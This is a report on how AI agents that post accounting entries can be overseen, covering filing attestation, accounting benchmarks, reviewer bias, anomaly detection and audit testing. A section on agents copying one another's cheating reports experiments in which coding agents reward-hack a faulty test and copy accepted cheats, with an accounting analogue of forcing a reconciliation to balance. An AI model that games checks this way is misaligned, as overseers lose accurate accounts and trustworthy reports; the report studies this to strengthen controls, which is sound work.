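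This is called an attestation, but it differs from a manager's attestation to ledger entries that an agent has already posted. The directors vouch for a completed return, and the bank must examine the figures before submitting them. The bank keeps the signed page in its files and sends the data electronically. An agent could fill in the return and explain unusual movements, but the signatories need time to read it before the deadline.

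The Federal Reserve has also required finance chiefs at the largest banks to attest to their stress-test data and the controls over it. This data can affect how much capital a bank must hold, so an agent that misclassified loans could make that requirement wrong even if the bank's reported profit was right.

Supervisors can demand that a bank amend its Call Report, and because individual banks' reports are largely public, investors may also see the correction. Under federal law, the lightest penalties apply only to inadvertent errors by banks that have procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. The bank has to prove that the error was inadvertent, which would be hard if it had routinely let an agent file without review.

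### Have AI errors reached company filings?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of generative AI introducing a material error into a listed company's securities filing. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because companies rarely explain how a mistake got into a draft.

O'Bannon (2026), in *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors*, reports that a quarter of executives admitted that AI errors in financial reporting had reached external audiences. Those audiences might be lenders or business partners as well as investors, so the figure does not measure how often filings contain errors.

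The nearest published example is a 2025 paper on the benefits of AI by the accounting firm KPMG. An investigation found that the paper was full of AI hallucinations, according to *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026). No investor relied on it as they would on a company's accounts, but KPMG advises other companies on how to check AI output, and its own review evidently failed.

The SEC's known cases have mostly concerned what companies claim about AI. Donohue describes the SEC's early 2025 settlement with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over misleading statements about its AI product. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's enforcement chief is also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Falcon Windsor and Insig AI recommend that annual reports explain how the company used generative AI.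 If a company writes that people checked every passage, it needs records showing they did.

### Could attestation after release work?

Data tags are the best candidate for after-the-fact review in a public filing. When the SEC introduced tagging in 2009, it temporarily limited liability for companies that tagged in good faith and corrected errors promptly after learning of them. That protection ended in 2014, but it shows that the SEC once accepted publishing first and correcting later. Officers' certifications still do not cover the tagged data as such.

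Even so, some tagging errors matter more than others. Choosing the wrong one of two similar labels for maintenance expense would mislead few people, but a scaling error that turned $6 million into $6 billion could mislead any investor whose software read the tag and not the page. A company could have software check every amount, sign, scale and date before filing, and have a specialist review a sample of the agent's label choices afterwards. This approach would save little time, because the tags are part of a report that people have to approve and sign anyway.

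After-the-fact attestation makes more sense for minor monthly returns to a supervisor. Suppose a bank reports the number of card payments it processed, the supervisor publishes only national totals, and the rules require no signature and allow routine corrections. An agent could submit the return if the count matched the payment system, and a named manager could review it within a week. The bank should ask its supervisor first, because a figure that seems trivial to the bank may determine a fee or prompt an inspection.

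## How often agents err and how often the errors are caught

Supporters of approval before posting and of attestation afterwards disagree partly about how often agents get entries wrong and how often a person or program notices. The number of errors that stay in the accounts depends on both rates.

A more accurate agent can leave more errors in the accounts if its reviewers become less attentive. Suppose the manufacturer's everyday agent posts 20,000 entries a month and gets 1% of them wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of those 200 errors, 40 remain. A new model then halves the number of errors to 100. Reviewers now rarely see a mistake, so they pay less attention and catch only 40%, which leaves 60. Researchers have measured agents' error rates many times, though mostly on invented companies, but they have hardly measured how often reviewers catch the errors.

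### Tasks from a month-end close

The most detailed test of agents' accuracy is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Mercor, which pays professionals to write training and test data for AI developers, built it with Ramp, which sells finance software. It has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end close. An agent might have to reconcile an account, post a batch of bills, explain a variance or build an accrual schedule. The request is short and usually doesn't name the files needed, so the agent has to find them, seven or eight on average, in records that contain deliberate contradictions. Accountants solved every task themselves and wrote a marking scheme for each, averaging about 14 yes-or-no criteria.

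Nine models tried each task eight times. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Completely correct answers were much rarer. The best model by that measure solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, and no model solved more than 2.6% all eight times. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. Schedules and accruals, the work that the manufacturer wants to hand over, were the hardest category for almost every model. Fable 5 met 51% of the criteria there, compared with 59% on reconciliations.

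Newer models do better. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, effectively a tie given margins of error of nearly five points. Some of the rise since July may be due to Mercor cutting the test to 100 tasks. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

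In the July tests, Mercor's experts attributed roughly seven in ten failures of the top three models to faulty reasoning, and far fewer to an inability to find information. A model might find a discrepancy early in the work, then leave it out of the final journal entry or contradict it. An approver who reads only the entry and its explanation would miss this, but might catch it by comparing the entry with the agent's log.

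An agent's budget can also affect its error rate. Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria when Mercor capped its budget at $1 a task and 56.4% at $50, while Muse Spark 1.1 barely improved with a larger budget. A finance department that lowers an agent's spending limit to save money may therefore be changing a control without realising it.

The 71.5% score combines criteria of differing importance, so it does not mean that 28.5% of entries are wrong. In a sample task that Mercor publishes, a law firm's records of costs advanced to clients show a balance of $0.00 in two places. The agent reported both balances correctly but failed a third criterion, which required it to report the difference between them as $0.00. A controller would hardly call that a misstatement. Other criteria concern amounts that would go straight into the ledger, but both kinds count equally in the overall score.

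### Accountants on similar tasks

A low score for an agent is also hard to interpret without knowing how a person would do. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, to do simplified versions of the tasks without AI. Their average score across four month-end scenarios was about 37%, and individual scores ranged from zero to about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

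The comparison somewhat favors the model. Mercor's experts originally designed the tasks to trip models up, so the tasks contain hidden requirements that build on one another, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. The task writers had expected junior accountants to average only 30% and mid-level ones 55%. Barton says the study tested detailed searching and instruction-following but not work such as dealing with clients.

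Even so, the result is a problem for the case for approval before posting, which tends to judge the agent against the approver. If an accountant reworks a complicated reconciliation under time pressure and gets a different answer from the agent, the accountant may well be wrong. But approvers don't usually start from scratch. Checking that an email says $8,000 is much easier than finding the email, and nobody in Mercor's study was checking someone else's answer.

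### Short questions and long tasks

*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) from DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, is a simpler test. It has 101 questions in eight categories, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. In an example from Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, a marketing firm's bank account shows a $450 payment to Staples, and the model has to name the account it belongs in, something like "Office Supplies".

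In an early round, the best of 19 models answered 77.3% correctly. Ignacio Brasca, an engineer at DualEntry, told Accounting Today that a model could score 92% on classifying transactions but only 30–40% on creating journal entries, which require several lines with exact debits and credits. On bank reconciliation, models that were good at arithmetic scored above 90%. Others failed because they invented intermediate steps or omitted deposits that the company had recorded but the bank had not yet received.

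ERP News reported that in a later round, however, models scored over 90% on journal entries as well as on classification, and that the difficulty lay in complex, multi-step work. By August, DualEntry had tested 42 models. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (Abaza, 2026) ranks Grok 4.5 first with 84.2%, ahead of GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 with 83.2%.

These scores are imprecise because the test has only 101 questions. The gap between 84.2% and 83.2% is one question. Each category has only 12 or 13 questions. The 92% on classification is 12 right out of 13, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%.

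Some of the changes over time are also hard to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% on an earlier version of DualEntry's leaderboard and 80.2% in August. GPT-4 scored 19.8% on that earlier version, but a guest article by Chun, DualEntry's finance chief, gives it 39.8%. The questions, tools or marking seem more likely to have changed than the models. Opus 5, which got everything right in Mercor's study of accountants, scored only 72.3% in DualEntry's August round, below the older Opus 4.6.

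Both publishers gain from their findings. DualEntry sells accounting software, and its staff argue that general models need the validation and specialised tools such software provides. Mercor sells datasets to AI developers, who will want more of them if their models still fail. Ramp has its own accounting agent. These interests don't make the scores wrong, and a study in which a model scored 100% does not obviously help a company sell difficult test questions. But neither company measured how often a particular agent errs on a controller's own entries, which is the error rate that controller would want to know.

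The low scores on APEX-Accounting are compatible with high accuracy on simple matching, partly because small error rates compound over a task with many parts. If a task has 14 parts and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task correctly only 49% of the time. At 99% per part, it does so 87% of the time. Similarly, an agent that completes a monthly task correctly 95% of the time has a 54% chance of getting it right every month for a year.

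Errors cluster in some tasks rather than occurring independently. If they had been independent in the July test, a model that met 56.4% of the criteria would almost never have solved a whole task, yet Fable 5 solved 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. Some tasks are easy for the agent throughout, while in others one early mistake spoils everything that depends on it.

The form of the test also affects how often an agent errs. The Staples question contains all the facts the model needs, as does a typical bank match, where the agent has two records with the same date and amount. An APEX task also pushes the agent to answer, because leaving it blank scores zero. COSO's reconciliation agent passes uncertain matches to a person, so it should make fewer errors on the rest. The benchmarks therefore support limits on what an agent may post alone, but they don't show that an agent confined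 to easy matches would make many errors.

### Errors that carry over into the next month

Most benchmarks reset the books after each task, but an agent preparing February's entries in a real ledger reads January's, including any it got wrong.

The accounting start-up Penrose tested agents' bookkeeping in 2025 with AccountingBench, which Benchek and colleagues cite as one of the few earlier tests of accounting agents. The agents closed the books of one real software company month after month, and Penrose compared the balances with those of a certified accountant. The best models stayed within about 5% of the accountant's balances in the first months, but errors accumulated and the gap later exceeded 15%. Some agents made a reconciliation balance by including unrelated transactions. Today's models are far stronger than those of mid-2025, so these percentages are out of date.

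Errors build up when nobody corrects them. Suppose an agent gets 1% of a company's account balances wrong each month, and the errors hit accounts at random. After a year, about 11% of the balances are wrong if nobody corrects them, compared with 1% if someone corrects each month's errors before the next month begins. Review after posting can prevent this buildup as well as approval before posting can, provided that the review finishes before the agent uses its old entries as examples.

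A small test on real books came out much better. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, gave an open-weight model one quarter's transactions from his own British company and had it prepare the value-added tax return. The model entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes for $2.73, and its net tax position was within 7 pence of the one people had calculated. But the people also had to find the invoices and work out the circumstances behind unclear payments, which the model received as notes. Errors can also cancel out in a net total. Even 59 perfect entries would show only that the error rate was probably below 5%.

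### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Some companies hope to use one agent to catch another's errors. The best evidence on how agents influence each other comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to write code, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or violate its instructions by writing code that produced the output the faulty test required.

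In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code and labelled it accepted or rejected. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

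Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. The record nearly always labelled the cheat as rejected, but the code still showed them how to pass the test.

In accounting, a reconciliation could be the equivalent of the faulty test. Suppose a bank feed drops a line, so the manufacturer's cash account can't balance with correct entries. One agent posts the missing $1,900 to a miscellaneous account, the reconciliation passes, and the system marks it complete. A later agent that looks up how the account was handled will find an accepted example to follow.

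Vaid's results support stopping such an entry before it posts. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% still cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Similarly, when an accountant reverses a wrong entry, both the entry and its reversal stay in the ledger. Approval before posting keeps the workaround out of the ledger, though agents may still find it in a queue of rejected drafts.

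A company could keep rejected drafts where agents can't read them and start each task in a new conversation. When agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they continued in the same conversation. The cheating rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

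If anything, the experiments suggest that agents are good at catching violations they can see in the work itself. Checking the $8,000 for the weekend repair is different because it depends on an email that the reviewing agent may not have, or may misread in the same way as the agent that posted the entry. Vaid used only programming tasks, each with a single faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows how often an accounting agent would start cheating on its own.

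### What human reviewers notice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It is the main threat to approval before posting, because approvers see the agent's answer before forming their own.

The nearest field evidence comes from *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They registered a trial that ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and planned to measure the quality and timeliness of accounts as well as efficiency. They surveyed 277 accountants and, according to CFO Dive, analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies with a provider of AI accounting software. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that accountants who used AI handled 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days faster, without a loss of quality.

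According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output at face value, even when it was flagged as uncertain, and they gained less from using the system.

This is a problem for a common design in which the agent flags doubtful entries and a junior accountant clears them, because a flag helps only if the person who sees it acts differently as a result. It also weakens sampling after posting if the same junior staff check the sample by reading the agent's explanations. A manager could assign the most experienced people to the few uncertain entries, which is easier when the agent posts the rest. If the agent lets a company close its books a week sooner, the company could also spend some of that week looking for errors before it reports.

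The findings don't include the share of wrong entries that reviewers caught. They also don't separate the effect of experience from other differences between senior and junior accountants, such as the clients they handle. MIT Sloan's account of the research recommends training in AI and clear standards of oversight, but nobody has yet shown how much either would raise the share of errors caught.

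In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate. Auditors who received it from their firm's AI system proposed smaller adjustments than those who received it from a human specialist. They trusted the AI too little, at least when it disagreed with the client. This finding and the earlier one can both hold. A reviewer may approve an agent's proposed entry because accepting it is easy, and later discount another program's warning about the same entry because acting on it would mean an argument with a colleague. Automation would then weaken review both before and after posting.

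### What software notices

A company that posts entries before anyone approves them relies heavily on programs that search the ledger for suspicious ones. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) compared the rule-based checks that auditors commonly use, several language models, and Isolation Forest, a machine-learning method that looks for entries that are easy to separate from the rest. It tested them on 5,000 synthetic entries, 50 of which were anomalous.

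| Method | Anomalies found, out of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 50 | 942 |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 |

The rules missed no anomalies but flagged 19% of the normal entries. At the manufacturer, where the agent posts 1,000 entries a day, that rate would produce about 190 false alarms daily. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 16 hours, and the accountants would soon stop reading them properly. Mistral 8B would produce two or three false alarms a day but would miss two anomalies in 50, which is a good trade-off for small routine entries.

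Kadir and colleagues also used a real ledger, with the names removed, but nobody had confirmed which of its entries were wrong. They used auditors' rules to label 329 of its 5,000 transactions as suspicious and measured how well the models agreed. Given the Isolation Forest result as a hint, Gemma 7B flagged 256 of the 329, along with 32 others. Without the hint, its false alarms rose to 1,973. Against these labels, a correctly flagged error that the rules had missed would have been scored as a false alarm.

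Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, suggest that agents may be less reliable than ordinary programs at finding defects in accounts. They generated a year of books for each of 30 synthetic Brazilian companies and planted two defects in each. A fixed rule could find the first kind, such as a duplicated posting, while the second kind, such as a private expense in the company's accounts, needed judgement. A rules engine found 93% of the first kind. Two agents, using Gemini and DeepSeek models, found 58% and 53%, even though they could run the rules engine themselves. In about four runs in ten, the agents used up their 60 permitted steps without reporting any defect.

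The agents found 58% and 29% of the defects that needed judgement, and the rules engine found none because it had no rules for them. The agents' scores may be too high because the agents could open a file that revealed the kinds of defect to look for, and the paper treats these results as exploratory.

Running the rules every time and letting the agent add to them has had mixed results. When Theodoro and Theodoro combined the rules' and the agent's results afterwards, the average expected loss per company, mostly in fines and unpaid tax, fell from about 9,140 to 5,073 reais. But in a later study with a better set of rules, an agent added only 9 real defects to what the rules found, along with 123 false alarms. Using the same AI model only to transcribe scanned pages, and leaving the search to the rules, cost less in 54 of the companies and more in none.

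Rules also miss defects. In one set of documents, the delivery stamps gave the month as a word, and the rules could not parse the date. They missed all 15 defects that depended on it, while the agent found all 15. A programmer could fix the rule in minutes once someone knew about the problem. This is a reason for the manufacturer to have an agent check a small sample for new kinds of error and a programmer add a rule for each one to the nightly check.

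### How often workflows include approval

Abaza cites recent surveys in which 97% of finance chiefs called human oversight critical and 14% completely trusted AI to produce accurate accounting data on its own. But published automations suggest that the people who build them often leave out human approval.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting AI models to other software. Only 167 of them (2.78%) required a person's approval between the model and an outside action such as sending an email or updating a database. In 1,592 the model's output reached the action directly, and in another 2,509 it passed only through automatic logic. About 4% of the templates in which the output could reach an outside action required a person's approval.

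In one template for handling invoices, a model extracts the amounts and the supplier from a scanned invoice, and ordinary code repairs the format and looks for duplicates. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks mainly catch malformed or duplicate output. A misread amount on a new invoice could pass them all and never reach the person.

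The templates are weak evidence about listed companies. Many are tutorials or demonstrations, few concern accounting, and a company that copies one may send the output to a system with its own approval step. The study covers how the workflows were designed, not what happened when people ran them. Still, an employee who builds an unofficial accruals agent will probably start from a similar template, which will probably not include an approver.

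### Measurements missing from live ledgers

Companies that already let agents post entries could answer most of the open questions from their own records. There appear to be no published figures from a large company's live ledger for any of the following:

- **Errors in posted entries.** The share of an agent's entries that turn out to be wrong, by type of entry, amount and model version. Reversals understate it, because they include only the errors that someone found.
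- **Errors that approvers miss.** The share of wrong drafts that people approve, and how it changes with the number of drafts and the reviewer's experience.
- **Time to discovery.** How many days a wrong entry stays in the ledger, and whether someone finds it before the books close.
- **Omissions.** How often an agent fails to record something it should have.
- **Accuracy at each level of confidence.** How closely an agent's confidence scores match its real accuracy, and whether that changes after an update.
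- **The same work by people.** The error rate of the accountants or fixed rules that the agent replaced.

A company could compare approval with attestation directly by randomly assigning half of the eligible entries to an approver and letting the agent post the rest for later review. After both groups had been checked, accountants who didn't know which group an entry came from would redo a sample from each.

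The accountants would need to redo about 4,700 entries from each group to distinguish reliably between 1% and 0.5% of entries still wrong. At ten minutes an entry, that is almost 1,600 hours of work across both groups. A large company could afford to do this once, but its lawyers might not want it to publish a precise estimate of the errors its controls had missed.

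## What an auditor can test

The outside auditor of a large listed company gives two opinions each year, one on the accounts and one on the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The auditor needs evidence for both, even if nobody has measured how often the company's AI agent makes mistakes. Accountants disagree about whether an agent that posts entries leaves enough evidence.

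The opinion on the accounts is the easier one, because the auditor can compare December's accrual for the maintenance contractor with the contractor's January invoice, which the agent did not help write. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, requires auditors to check the figures directly, however good the controls look.

The standard does not let the auditor infer that a control works because her checks found no errors, so correct figures are not enough to support her opinion on the company's controls. Her checks also don't count as part of those controls. If she finds a material error that the company would have missed, that is a sign of a material weakness.

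### How auditors test a control

The auditor often starts with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the accounts and questioning the staff at each important step. She then chooses to test the controls that matter most to her conclusion. According to the PCAOB, this choice depends on whether a control addresses the risk, not on whether it is preventive or detective. Approval before posting therefore has no advantage over attestation afterwards merely because approval is preventive and attestation is detective.

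The auditor tests whether the control would work if people operated it as designed, and whether they do operate it that way. The standard ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking, watching, inspecting documents and redoing the control. Asking is never enough on its own. For the $8,000 repair estimate, she might ask the controller how he reviews such entries, watch him review one, inspect his dated approval, and work out the accrual herself from the plant manager's email.

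Under attestation, the auditor would redo some of the 300 entries that the accountants sampled that month. She would also check that they drew the sample at random, follow a few errors through to their correction, and try to post an entry above the $20,000 limit in a test copy of the system.

An auditor needs more evidence for a control over large or subjective amounts than for one over routine amounts such as rent. A control can still be effective if one review is missed in a year. But a later check meant to make up for a weakness elsewhere must be precise enough to catch a material misstatement. A manager's sign-off after a glance at the month's total would not be precise enough.

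### Why ordinary software needs fewer tests

A program that blocks entries above $20,000 applies the same test to every entry. AS 2201 therefore generally treats an automated control as lower risk than a manual one if the general IT controls work. Those controls cover who can use a system, how people develop and change its programs, and how the company runs it. The auditor might test one entry below the limit and one above it, then spend most of her time checking whether anyone could have changed the limit.

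She can also rely on the result in later years, which the standard calls benchmarking. She tests the program thoroughly in the first year. In later years, if the general IT controls still work and she can verify that the program has not changed, she may conclude that it remains effective without repeating the tests. After a while she has to set a new baseline, especially if the business has changed. The standard gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts. That control stops working once someone posts credits to the account, even if the program has not changed.

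Benchmarking suits stable programs that the auditor can identify and date. The PCAOB considers it especially effective for purchased software that the vendor doesn't let customers modify, because that restriction makes changes unlikely.

### What changes with an agent

An agent's answers can vary even if nobody changes anything. If it misreads 5% of emails about unbilled repairs, a single test would still pass 95% of the time. The auditor would need 59 correct results in a row to say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 5%.

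The assumption about purchased software also fails for a hosted AI model, because the vendor can change the model even if the customer cannot. If the vendor updates it four times in a year, the company uses five versions, and testing each version 59 times would take 295 tests.

AS 2201 warns that an automated control may depend on related files, tables and parameters, such as the rate table behind an interest calculation. An agent's equivalents include its instructions, the documents it can search and the past entries it uses as examples. Some of these change every day, so the auditor can't treat the agent as unchanged just because its model version is the same.

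The date of a change matters too. The auditor's opinion on ICFR is about the position at year-end, which is 31 December for the manufacturer. If the company replaces its controls during the year, she can ignore the old ones for that opinion, as long as the new ones have run long enough for her to test them. But if she wants to rely on the controls so that she can check fewer figures, she needs evidence for the whole period of reliance. A new model installed on 10 December would cause problems for both purposes. A month-end control that depends on it would run only once before year-end, and the evidence from January to November would be about the previous model. The company could avoid this by keeping the same model version throughout the last quarter, if the vendor allows it.

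COSO lists several ways to get evidence about a system whose outputs vary. The company can run it on test cases with known answers, compare it with other models or fixed algorithms, monitor its outputs for drift, have people redo some of its work, or pay an outsider to validate it. The auditor can then examine how the company did these checks and repeat some of them.

The auditor can still use benchmarking, which takes less work, for the ordinary software around the agent, such as the posting limits and the nightly comparison with purchase orders, because these are fixed programs. This is a practical reason to keep the limits out of the agent's instructions, where she would have to test whether the model follows them.

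### An approver can still rely on the AI

A company relies on AI, in COSO's sense, if an AI system's output is part of management's evidence that a control is well designed or works. COSO gives a pair of examples:

- **Reliance.** An AI system matches journal entries to supporting documents. Management reviews the results and approves the posting, using only the AI's output.
- **No reliance.** The AI suggests matches. The control owner redoes the matching for all the items or a sample of them, and documents the review and approval.

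A person approves the posting in both examples, so a company can require approval before posting and still rely on the AI. If the manufacturer's controller reads the agent's summary, finds it sensible and clicks "approve", his click is evidence that he saw the summary but not that the repair took place.

When a company relies on an AI system, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. If the company does not rely on the AI, it may keep proportionately less evidence. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to auditing IT controls, adds that general IT controls can matter in both cases but matter significantly more when the company relies on the AI.

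Applied to the manufacturer, the definition gives roughly these results:

| Arrangement | Is the company relying on the AI? | What the auditor needs to test |
|---|---|---|
| The controller approves from the agent's summary | Yes | The agent and the IT controls over it, as well as the approval |
| The controller opens the email and contract, works out the accrual and approves it | No | Mainly the controller's work |
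| The agent posts, and accountants redo a random sample | Probably, because the agent has already posted the entries and nobody redoes most of them | The sampling, limits and nightly checks, and the IT controls over the agent |
| The agent posts, and a manager signs after reading the agent's monthly report | Yes | The agent and its IT controls, because the signature adds almost nothing |

An approver who checks the documents needs a way to show it. Rejected drafts, corrected amounts and notes written before he opened the agent's answer are better evidence than a year of correct entries, which isn't enough because the entries might have been correct without him. System timestamps can also suggest that he didn't check. If he approved 4,000 accruals in an hour, he spent less than a second on each, on average.

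One of the main attractions of approval before posting is that auditors already know how to test a person who examines the evidence. This advantage is weaker if the approver examines only the agent's account of the evidence, because the auditor must then test both the approver's review and the accuracy of that account. In that case, a well-run sample of entries reviewed after posting may be more useful to the auditor.

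### Who prepared this entry?

Auditors must also look for fraud by managers who override controls that otherwise work. Under the PCAOB's AS 2401, they must learn how entries reach the ledger, who can initiate them and what approvals they need. They must then select entries, examine the supporting documents, and ask finance staff about unusual activity. They must test some entries even if the controls over them are effective.

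The standard lists features that inappropriate entries often share. These entries may involve seldom-used accounts, have round amounts, come at the end of a period with little or no explanation, or come from people who do not usually make entries. Auditors can use software to search the whole ledger for these features.

An agent undermines at least two of these searches. It can attach a fluent explanation to every entry, so a search for missing explanations finds nothing. The search for unusual preparers also fails, which is more worrying. A finance chief who wants a higher profit no longer has to post the entry himself, which would look odd. If he has access, he can tell the agent to leave out a few accruals, or he can change its instructions so that it estimates repair costs 5% lower. The ledger then lists the agent as the preparer, which doesn't look unusual because the agent posts 1,000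 entries a day.

The "prepared by" field therefore needs more than one name, because the auditor needs to know which agent drafted the entry, who gave it the task, who last changed its instructions and who approved the result. She should probably treat a change made to the agent's instructions in the last week of December much as she would a large manual entry.

How the agent connects to the ledger affects what an auditor can see. BDO distinguishes agents built into the accounting system, outside agents that work through its screens, and "headless" agents that connect directly through a programming interface. An agent that works through the screens with an accountant's login will appear in the records as that accountant.

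Auditors learn less from interviewing an agent than from interviewing a person. An accountant whose boss pressed her to change a figure may tell the auditor about it, but the only record of the same instruction to an agent is a log, if the company kept one. If the auditor asks the agent months later why it accrued $8,000, it will generate a new explanation, which may not match what happened.

Some of the older tests work well on agents. AS 2401 mentions automatic reports of entries that the system refused or that fell outside set limits, and such a report could reveal an agent trying to post a large accrual in pieces. The standard also requires the auditor to compare some of last year's estimates with what happened afterwards, to check whether management's judgement was biased. If an agent had set thousands of repair accruals 5% too low, comparing them with the later invoices would reveal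 the error.

The auditor also needs a complete list of entries to search. PCAOB staff listed failure to test completeness among the common deficiencies in audits of smaller public companies, and saw firms use IT specialists to help with this testing. One simple test is to add all the listed entries to the opening balances and check whether the results match the closing balances. This would expose a batch missing from the list because the company forgot to include the connection an agent used to post it, but not an accrual that the agent never made.

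### Records for one accrual

COSO wants companies to keep enough information about important AI processes to support an investigation or audit, including logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions, parameters and plugins. For the $38,000 maintenance accrual, the file might contain the following:

| Record | Contents | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own user ID, its permissions and who started the task | Whether it had authority to prepare or post the entry |
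| Model | Name, exact version, settings and connected tools | Whether anything changed since the last test |
| Instructions | The standing instructions in force that day, the request itself, and who approved the latest change | Whether someone steered the result |
| Inputs | The purchase order, the plant's confirmation and the manager's email, as they stood when the agent read them | Whether the evidence supports $38,000 |
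| Steps | Searches, calculations and actions in other systems | Whether the agent found something and then ignored it |
| Output | The original draft, explanation, sources and any confidence score | Whether the posted entry differs from the draft |
| Review | Who approved or sampled the entry, when, which documents they opened and what they changed | Whether a competent person examined the evidence |
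| Later changes | Corrections, the January reversal and the $36,500 invoice | How close the estimate was, and whether someone dealt with any error |

The saved inputs and output matter most because the auditor may be unable to reproduce the entry. The vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time she arrives, and even the same model might give a different answer. With the original email, she can still judge whether $8,000 was reasonable. If the old model is available, she could run the same email through it 20 times to see how much the figure varies, but that wouldn't show whether the figure is right.

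KPMG suggests asking to what extent, if any, logs of an agent's key actions are available. Companies should also ask how long the vendor keeps them. If the vendor deletes logs after 30 days, those for an April accrual will be gone when the year-end audit begins.

Keeping everything would be expensive, and much of it would go unread. COSO says how much to keep should depend on how important the process is, and describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork". The manufacturer might keep a short record for a $900 match between two existing documents and the full file for every estimate.

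### What a vendor's control report leaves out

The company that sells an agent holds much of the evidence about it. Auditors have long used SOC 1 reports to deal with this problem for outside payroll firms and hosted accounting systems. In a SOC 1 report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting, according to the Journal of Accountancy. One audit of the provider can then serve hundreds of customers.

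Some reports cover only the design of the controls, and under AS 2201 these reports are not evidence that the controls worked. A fuller report includes tests and an opinion on the results. The customer's auditor still has to consider which applications and controls it covers, the test results, and how much time has passed since the tests ended. Suppose the manufacturer's vendor has a report for the nine months to September and updates the agent's model in November. The report doesn't cover the new model, so the auditor would have to ask about the change and possibly gather more evidence.

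The report's scope may be a bigger problem than its dates. A report can show that the vendor restricts server access and tests software before release without covering whether the agent reads repair emails correctly. KPMG says that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of agents, and that companies may be limited in how far they can rely on vendors' controls for the reliability of AI results. It advises companies to check whether the report has control objectives specific to the agents or includes the agents under the objectives for the whole accounting system. If the vendor rents its model from another firm, the customer may need that firm's report too.

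Most SOC 1 reports also assume that the customer operates certain controls. KPMG expects these controls to become more important as vendors build AI into their products, and expects people at the customer to perform them. A company that drops its approval step because the vendor has a clean report might be dropping a control that the report depends on.

Other documents are weaker substitutes. A SOC 2 report covers matters such as security, availability and privacy, and may support some general IT controls. KPMG says that vendors' AI certifications can help a company assess risk but generally don't address the points in a process where misstatements could arise.

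The customer can produce some of the missing evidence itself. AS 2201 lets an auditor test the customer's controls over a provider's work, and gives the example of a customer independently redoing selected items. The manufacturer's accountants do this when they check 15 random entries a day against documents the agent didn't write. These checks let them show the auditor how often the agent's entries were right, even though they can't see inside the vendor's model.

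### Are the existing standards enough?

AS 2201, AS 2401 and the staff's 2025 reminder about journal entries don't mention AI. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says AI in auditing is still largely governed by "legacy standards", though it is writing mainly about the tools auditors themselves use.

The newest guidance is *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, published in October 2026 by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the profession's national body. As a practice aid, it advises auditors and does not amend the PCAOB's standards for public companies. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), the aid explains how AI differs from conventional automation and how that may affect an auditor's assessment of risk. It also warns that an audit team may need people who understand AI and data as well as auditing.

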